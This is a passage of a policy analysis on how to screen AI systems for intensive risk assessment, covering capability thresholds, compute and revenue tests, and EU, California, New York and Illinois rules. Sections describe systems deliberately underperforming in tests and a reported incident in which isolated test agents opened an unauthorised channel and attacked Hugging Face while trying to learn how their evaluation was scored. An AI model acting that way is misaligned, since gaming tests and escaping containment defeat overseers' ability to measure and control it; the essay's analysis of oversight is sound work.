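Caputo and colleagues propose a different order, based on which method is feasible. Risk managers should estimate likelihood and severity where they can, use representative scenarios where they can't, and use capability tests where scenarios aren't feasible either. Cyber attacks suit the first method because there is a baseline, existing reporting channels will capture many attacks, and small AI-aided attacks will probably come before large ones. The severity of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate.

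This order can conflict with tiered assessment, because the most dangerous risks may have the least data. A regulator who treated "quantitative" and "intensive" as synonyms would study ransomware closely and loss of control superficially. More intensive work on loss of control could mean more tests, more time with the system and more independent reviewers, even if it produces a set of scenarios with very wide ranges.

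### Turning a risk limit into a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk estimates mainly to decide where capability thresholds should be. Estimates of risk are still too unreliable, in their view, to decide on their own whether a company may release a system. Capabilities are easier to test, but a capability threshold on its own does not show how much harm it allows. Their procedure connects the two:

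1. A company or regulator states how much risk is acceptable.
2. Experts build risk models that connect AI capabilities to harm.
3. They find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back below.
4. That capability becomes the threshold, and any system that reaches it must have those safeguards.

In the ransomware scenario, suppose a regulator decides that AI may add no more than $50 million to the expected yearly damage of $102 million. A panel estimates the damage at five capability levels. The figure for level 3 comes from the earlier example, and the others are invented. The last column assumes safeguards that stop four out of five criminal groups from getting any help.

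| Capability level | Expected damage per year | Increase due to AI | Increase with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $108 million | $6 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $122 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| 3 | $175 million | $73 million | $15 million |
| 4 | $260 million | $158 million | $32 million |
| 5 | $390 million | $288 million | $58 million |

The increase first exceeds $50 million at level 3, so level 3 becomes the threshold for these safeguards. At level 5 these safeguards are no longer enough, so level 5 becomes a second threshold, which requires stronger ones. Once these thresholds are set, testers need only measure a new system's capability and check its safeguards. The experts quantify the risk once and return when the estimates expire, as with any reused risk model.

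But if the true increase at level 2 is three times the panel's figure, it is $60 million, and testers will wrongly clear every system they place at that level. Partly for this reason, Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform the thresholds without determining them. A regulator unsure of the panel's figure could set the threshold at level 2, though this would impose safeguards on some systems that may not need them.

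Setting the limit is a political choice. Whoever sets it has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and allow for uncertainty about all of these. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set it, though they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. They also point out that a stated limit makes it harder to wait for the result before deciding what is acceptable.

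In their memo, Caputo and colleagues likewise recommend starting from expected harm. Schuett and Wisakanto are co-authors, so the memo is not independent support for the two proposals discussed here.

### How far companies have followed the proposal

Companies have adopted only the capability thresholds from the proposal. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that some companies had defined such thresholds, but that none appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. The Seoul commitments of that year allowed companies to define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other means, so companies could meet the commitments without stating a risk limit.

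According to Mylius, all the frontier companies had published safety frameworks with capability thresholds and safeguards by September 2025. Some said they looked for hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but none described a structured method in detail. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether a threshold keeps risk below any particular level.

Capability thresholds also leave gaps when companies use them as a light assessment. Caputo and colleagues note that tests establish only a minimum for what a system can do, and that a system with uneven abilities may fail the chosen task but be dangerous in some other way. Thresholds for dangerous skills also do not cover harm from incompetence. For example, a system that gives hospitals confident but wrong advice may never come near a threshold for hacking or weapons.

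### What bands and words conceal

Bands can hide large disagreements. In the earlier example, the likelihood was between one in 1,000 and one in 100, and the number of deaths was between 700 and 40,000. An assessor with the lowest values in mind would expect 0.7 deaths, and one with the highest in mind would expect 400. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 500, but both assessors would record the same two bands. In PRA for AI, a team re-examines its reasoning when the members' risk levels differ significantly, so it might never discover this disagreement.

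Likelihood bands can also separate assessors who almost agree, such as two who estimate 0.9% and 1.1%. Narrower bands would make this more common, but fewer assessors who disagree widely would end up in the same band. Asking each assessor to write down a best guess and a range as well as the band would expose both problems and take little extra time.

Thresholds expressed in words are even easier to interpret loosely. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards for any system that gives "significant help" to novices, and a trial shows that the system raises their success rate from 10% to 25%. A critic can argue that the help is significant because the rate more than doubled, while the company can argue that it isn't because three in four novices still fail. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise company policies for lacking numerical thresholds that would prevent such loose readings, and for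 typically relying on internal evaluation without enough outside oversight.

Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument about wording, but Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk limit may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. In the ransomware example, the level 3 estimate depends on three probabilities that AI raises. If the panel lowered each by a twentieth, the increase due to AI would fall from $73 million to $48 million, and the threshold would move from level 3 to level 4. Nobody could prove that such small changes were dishonest. The panel that sets the threshold should therefore be independent of the companies that have to meet it, which is easier to arrange for one shared set of estimates than for a new set with every release.

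## Deciding which systems get the intensive assessment

Tiered assessment depends on picking out the dangerous systems before anyone has studied them in depth. A screening test does this with little effort, but it can miss a dangerous system or waste scarce expert time by flagging a safe one. Governments and companies already sort AI systems by training compute, developer revenue, similarity to earlier models and tested capability. They use these tests to decide who has legal duties or which systems need stronger safeguards, but none of the tests leads to a compulsory estimate of the probability of harm.

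### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. Engineers usually approximate it as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. With 200 billion parameters, it takes 1.8 × 10²⁵. The European Union's line falls between the two. Under the AI Act, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations presumably has "high impact capabilities" and counts as posing systemic risk.

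A developer can calculate training compute in minutes, before training starts, which leaves months to recruit a panel. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4 among the models above the compute threshold. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and is now far behind the most capable models, so a panel would probably learn little from assessing a similar model today.

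A compute threshold also misses models that developers train efficiently. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year (an illustrative rate), an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁵ in two years. After that, models with the same ability can fall below the threshold.

The EU has a way to correct each error. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model's capabilities do not pose systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists some of the criteria, including the quality of the training data and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Both corrections take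 expert time, so the EU can use them only for a few models.

A model above the line needs a full risk assessment, but as noted earlier, its developer may state the results in words.

### Developer revenue

California's law adds a financial test. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois have copied both thresholds.

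| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as California, with faster incident reports |
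| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, but it mainly measures whether the company can afford the paperwork. A well-funded start-up might spend a billion dollars on training and earn almost nothing. If it trains its model with more than 10²⁶ operations, California requires a basic transparency report and incident reports, but no summary of catastrophic risks. New York's law originally covered developers based on the cost of their compute, which would have been a better test for such a company. Lawmakers agreed to replace it with the revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

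Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. An earlier draft would have covered more companies and required independent audits. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the audits would have started only in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. A later Assembly analysis reports that the bill's supporters dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. The law's reach therefore depended on politics and the supply of auditors as well as on the danger of the systems.

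The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the risk only has to be "foreseeable and material", so nobody has to estimate how likely it is. The single-incident requirement also excludes damage that builds up from many small attacks. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, each successful attack costs about $0.8 million, so even a thousand-fold increase in the number of attacks would not produce one that meets the definition.

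Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says auditors check whether the developer meets its obligations and whether its internal controls work. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires their report to include, among other things, any material departures from the rules and an assessment of the controls, but it doesn't require an estimate of the risk. A developer could therefore pass the audit by faithfully following a framework that underestimates the danger.

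### Similarity to an earlier model

A developer that has thoroughly assessed one model may be able to skip some of the work for the next. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets developers reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Developers also don't have to publish summaries for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

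Comparing two models takes far less work than convening a new panel, and it suits the minor updates that make up many releases. It is less reliable at catching gradual change. If each model is 5% riskier than the one before, every comparison looks reassuring, but the risk doubles after about 14 releases. Developers can avoid this by comparing each model with the last one that received a full assessment.

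A new model can also differ in risk from a previously assessed model with the same abilities. If the new model costs a tenth as much to run, criminals may make more attempts with it. If the earlier assessment is 18 months old, criminals' methods may have changed since then. A comparison should therefore include price, access and the age of the evidence as well as test scores.

### Tested capability

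Companies' own frameworks rely mainly on capability tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A system at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it requires safeguards before release. A system at the Critical level could open up new routes, and it requires safeguards during development too. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2).

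These tests measure something much closer to danger than compute or revenue, so they can catch a small but capable model. They also take the most work. Evaluators have to build the tasks, give the system suitable tools, and try to bring out its full ability. They may then need specialists to interpret the results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, concluded that without safeguards, the system could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Someone who knows weapons development had to decide where that threshold lay, even though a screening test is supposed to save such people's time.

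A company can loosen its screen by flagging every system that might have crossed a threshold, rather than waiting for proof that it has. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber attacks as a precaution. In August it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it placed the system at that level. This approach catches more of the dangerous systems, but it also flags more systems that aren't dangerous.

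At both companies, a higher level leads to stronger safeguards or restricted access. Neither company's thresholds trigger an estimate of expected harm. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to have capability thresholds of this kind but let them write the definitions, so these developers still decide which of their systems deserve closer study.

### How loose a screen can be

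Suppose 200 AI systems come out in a year and ten of them are dangerous. A strict screen catches 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A loose one catches 98% and wrongly flags 15%. If, as in the earlier estimates, each flagged system needs nine panels of nine people and each specialist sits on four panels a year, one assessment takes up about 20 specialists for the year.

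| | Strict screen | Loose screen | No screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems assessed | 9 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Other systems assessed | 9.5 | 28.5 | 190 |
| Total assessments | 18.5 | 38.3 | 200 |
| Dangerous systems missed (average) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Specialists needed | 375 | 776 | 4,050 |

The loose screen finds 0.8 additional dangerous systems but requires 19.8 more assessments, or about 25 for each additional dangerous system. At SaferAI's cost of $10,000 per panel, that comes to about $2.2 million. In the ransomware example, AI added $73 million a year to the expected damage, so the loose screen would easily be worth the money, but it also requires 400 more specialists.

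If an institute has only 375 specialists and adopts the loose screen anyway, each system gets about half the time. If a thorough assessment recognises 95% of the dangerous systems it examines and a rushed one recognises 75%, the institute finds 8.6 dangerous systems with the strict screen (95% of 9) and only 7.4 with the loose screen (75% of 9.8). The screen should therefore be as loose as the available experts can handle without rushing. Anything that lowers the expert hours per assessment, such as reusing estimates, allows a looser screen with the same staff.

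All these rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Finding out how many dangerous models were trained with less than 10²⁵ operations would require studying models below that threshold, which is the work the threshold is meant to avoid.

### Combining two screens

Two strict screens can do better than one loose one. Suppose the two screens err independently, and a system gets an intensive assessment if either flags it. A dangerous system is overlooked only if both screens miss it, which happens 1% of the time. Together, the screens wrongly flag about 10% of the other systems.

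| Rule | Total assessments | Dangerous systems missed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| One strict screen | 18.5 | 1 |
| One loose screen | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Either of two strict screens | 28.4 | 0.1 |
| Both of two strict screens | 8.6 | 1.9 |

The "either" rule misses half as many dangerous systems as the loose screen and needs a quarter fewer assessments. The state laws use the "both" rule, applying their main duties only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds. This keeps the number of covered companies small, but it misses dangerous systems whose developers fall below either threshold.

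The benefit of the "either" rule depends on choosing screens that fail for different reasons. Compute and capability make a good pair. A small, efficient model may fall below the compute threshold but score well on capability tests, while a large model may exceed the threshold but score badly because evaluators gave it the wrong tools. Two hacking benchmarks would be a poor pair, because a system that underperforms on one would probably underperform on the other.

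### Small models with tools or further training

Connecting a model to tools, or letting it work on a problem for hours instead of seconds, can make it more dangerous. Neither changes the result of a compute screen, because neither adds training operations.

California's definition counts the operations used in fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, but these rarely change the total much. If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 10²³ to teach it to find software flaws, the total rises by only 0.2%. The model remains at about half of California's threshold, even if it has become much better at breaking into computers.

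The European Code handles this better, at least for models above the EU's line. Developers can base the trigger points for its lighter tests on the tools a model has or the compute available when people use it. A worrying result can lead to a broader or deeper assessment. However, the Code covers developers of models, not companies that build systems from them. If a small firm turns a model below the line into a capable hacking agent, no one has to run these tests unless the Commission designates the model.

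California requires a new transparency report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, but the developer's own framework defines "substantially." A clearer rule would require a new capability test whenever a system gains a listed power, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. Evaluators would test the complete system, since the model may be harmless without those powers.

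### Open models that catch up

Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's supervision. Open models often match the abilities of frontier systems within months. A screen for the most advanced current systems will miss these models, even though the same abilities justified an intensive assessment a year earlier.

An open model may be more dangerous than the frontier system it matches. In the ransomware example, a system at capability level 3 added $73 million a year to expected damage without safeguards, but only $15 million with safeguards that stopped four out of five groups. A criminal can remove the safeguards from an open model, so the increase could return to $73 million. The company that releases the model may also have little revenue, since it gives the model away.

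Raising the compute threshold as the frontier advances would make this problem worse. EU law requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and California's Department of Technology must review its definitions every year. Society's ability to adapt is some reason to raise a threshold, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the set of models with systemic risk may change for this reason, among others. But society has to adapt first. If small companies have not improved their defences, a level 3 system is as useful to ransomware groups as it was a year ago. California's legislators recognised part of the problem in SB 53, finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

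A fixed capability threshold would catch open models, but the number of systems above it would grow every year. For misuse, assessors could limit the work by focusing on the first open model to reach each capability level. Once criminals can freely download one such model, a second with the same abilities and price adds little risk. Assessors can reuse the panel's estimates for that level, so the main new question is how many more criminals will get access. The assessment must come before release, because the developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

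### Systems that behave differently when tested

A capability screen fails if a system performs worse in tests than in use, and lowering the threshold for flagging systems does not help much. Suppose the screen flags systems that solve at least 50% of its tasks, and a dangerous system could solve 80% but solves only 10% in the test. Lowering the threshold to 30% would flag many more ordinary systems and still miss the dangerous one.

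Training compute is useful for this decision because it does not depend on how the system behaves. If a model was trained with ten times as much compute as its predecessor but scores no better on hacking tasks, evaluators should find out why before they put it in a lower tier. They could train it briefly on similar tasks, since a sudden jump in its scores would suggest that it already had the ability. They could also compare its test results with logs of real use.

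These checks can flag a deceptive system for the intensive assessment, but the experts there may rely on the same misleading scores. For loss of control, assessors should therefore spend some of the extra time investigating whether the test results are trustworthy before a panel bases estimates on them.

### Harm before release

Screening a system just before release is too late if it causes harm during development. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded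 that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

California law requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, and giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Large developers must also assess the risks of internal use, but they normally send the state a summary only every three months. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a similar schedule. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted three days, could start and end between two summaries.

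Assessing systems before internal use would close part of this gap. But developers must test a system's hacking ability to know whether it is dangerous, and in this case the test was the source of the danger, so they need an estimate before the first test. Caputo and colleagues recommend sorting systems into risk tiers repeatedly, beginning before the main training run with an estimate of what the system will be able to do. The European Code similarly requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached, and they may give the answer as a probability distribution. Such forecasts can soon be checked against what happened, so generalist forecasters could help make them and build up a record of accuracy.

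Developers could then increase a system's access in steps, using evidence from each step to justify the next. They might first test it on a machine with no network connection, then on a simulated network, and only later with limited access to the internet. Experts could focus the intensive assessment on the test environment, because one well-studied environment can serve many systems. A company trains many versions that it never releases, and convening a separate panel for each would quickly exhaust the supply of experts. But engineers would have to reassess the environment as systems become more capable, because newer agents may be able to escape an environment that contained earlier ones.

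### Small risks that add up

The 190 other systems in the example are not perfectly safe. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999¹⁹⁰ ≈ 17%

If each of the ten dangerous systems has a 2% chance, the chance for at least one of them is 18%. The intensive assessments would then address only about half the total risk, even if the screen made no errors.

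Similarly, Caputo and colleagues point out that most discussion concerns how each company manages its own risks, but society accepts the risk from all of them together. A regulator could set a limit on the total risk from the lower tier and divide it equally among the systems. If the limit is 2% a year, each of the 190 systems is allowed an annual risk of about one in 9,400, which is far too small to verify from experience.

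The simple sum probably overstates the risk of misuse, since criminals can choose a stronger system. It suits mistakes better, such as bad advice to hospitals, because each additional system in use adds opportunities for error.

The risks may not be independent either. If all 190 systems use the same open model and share one flaw, they might all fail together or not at all. The expected number of catastrophes would still be 0.19 a year, but the chance of any would be only 0.1%, and all 190 would happen at once. A regulator should therefore also look for components that many lower-tier systems share. One intensive assessment of a popular open model could reduce the risk from dozens of products, none of which would warrant a panel by itself.

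### Finding the systems that a screen missed

Assessors can test whether a screen works by intensively assessing a random sample of the systems it leaves in the lower tiers, but a small sample will probably miss a dangerous system. The strict screen leaves about 181 systems in those tiers, and on average one of them is dangerous. A random sample of ten has only about a 6% chance of including it. Assessing those ten would also take about 200 specialists, more than half as many as the flagged systems need.

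Random checks are better at revealing a badly broken screen. If a tenth of the systems in the lower tiers were dangerous, ten checks would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Random checks also discourage cheating, because a developer that designs a model to stay just below a threshold cannot be sure of avoiding scrutiny. A regulator short of experts could begin each check with a few days of capability testing and convene panels only if the results were surprising.

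Reassessing systems after incidents uses experts' time much more efficiently than random checks. Suppose a dangerous system has a 50% chance of causing a noticeable near miss in a year, and any other system has a 2% chance. About four lower-tier systems a year would then have a near miss, and one in eight of these would be dangerous, compared with one in 181 systems checked at random. Reassessing these four would have a 50% chance of finding the missed dangerous system.

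This depends on hearing about near misses, and the state laws require developers to report few of them. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York gives them 72 hours, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. An intrusion that hurts nobody and costs less than $1 billion counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify.

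The European Code goes further and requires developers to consider serious incidents when they decide whether to assess a model more deeply. They may also have to review their safety framework after incidents or near misses involving their own models or similar ones. An attack by one company's agents could therefore lead its competitors to check their own test environments.

### What would still get through

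Even with all these measures, a small model that underperforms in tests could get through both the compute screen and the capability screen. Random checks would probably miss it too, and reassessment would begin only after something had gone wrong. That may be soon enough for ransomware, where damage grows over many attacks, but an engineered pandemic might happen without an earlier near miss to trigger reassessment.

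Screens also cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. Broad, shallow hazard reviews in the lower tiers protect best against this, but they take time from people who might otherwise sit on panels.

Finally, some developers will fall outside the rules. New York's law exempts in-state universities doing academic research on AI models, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Someone who fine-tunes an open model for a ransomware group will not ask for an assessment. The only practical time to estimate that risk is before the original developer publishes the model, and the estimate has to include what other people could later modify it to do.
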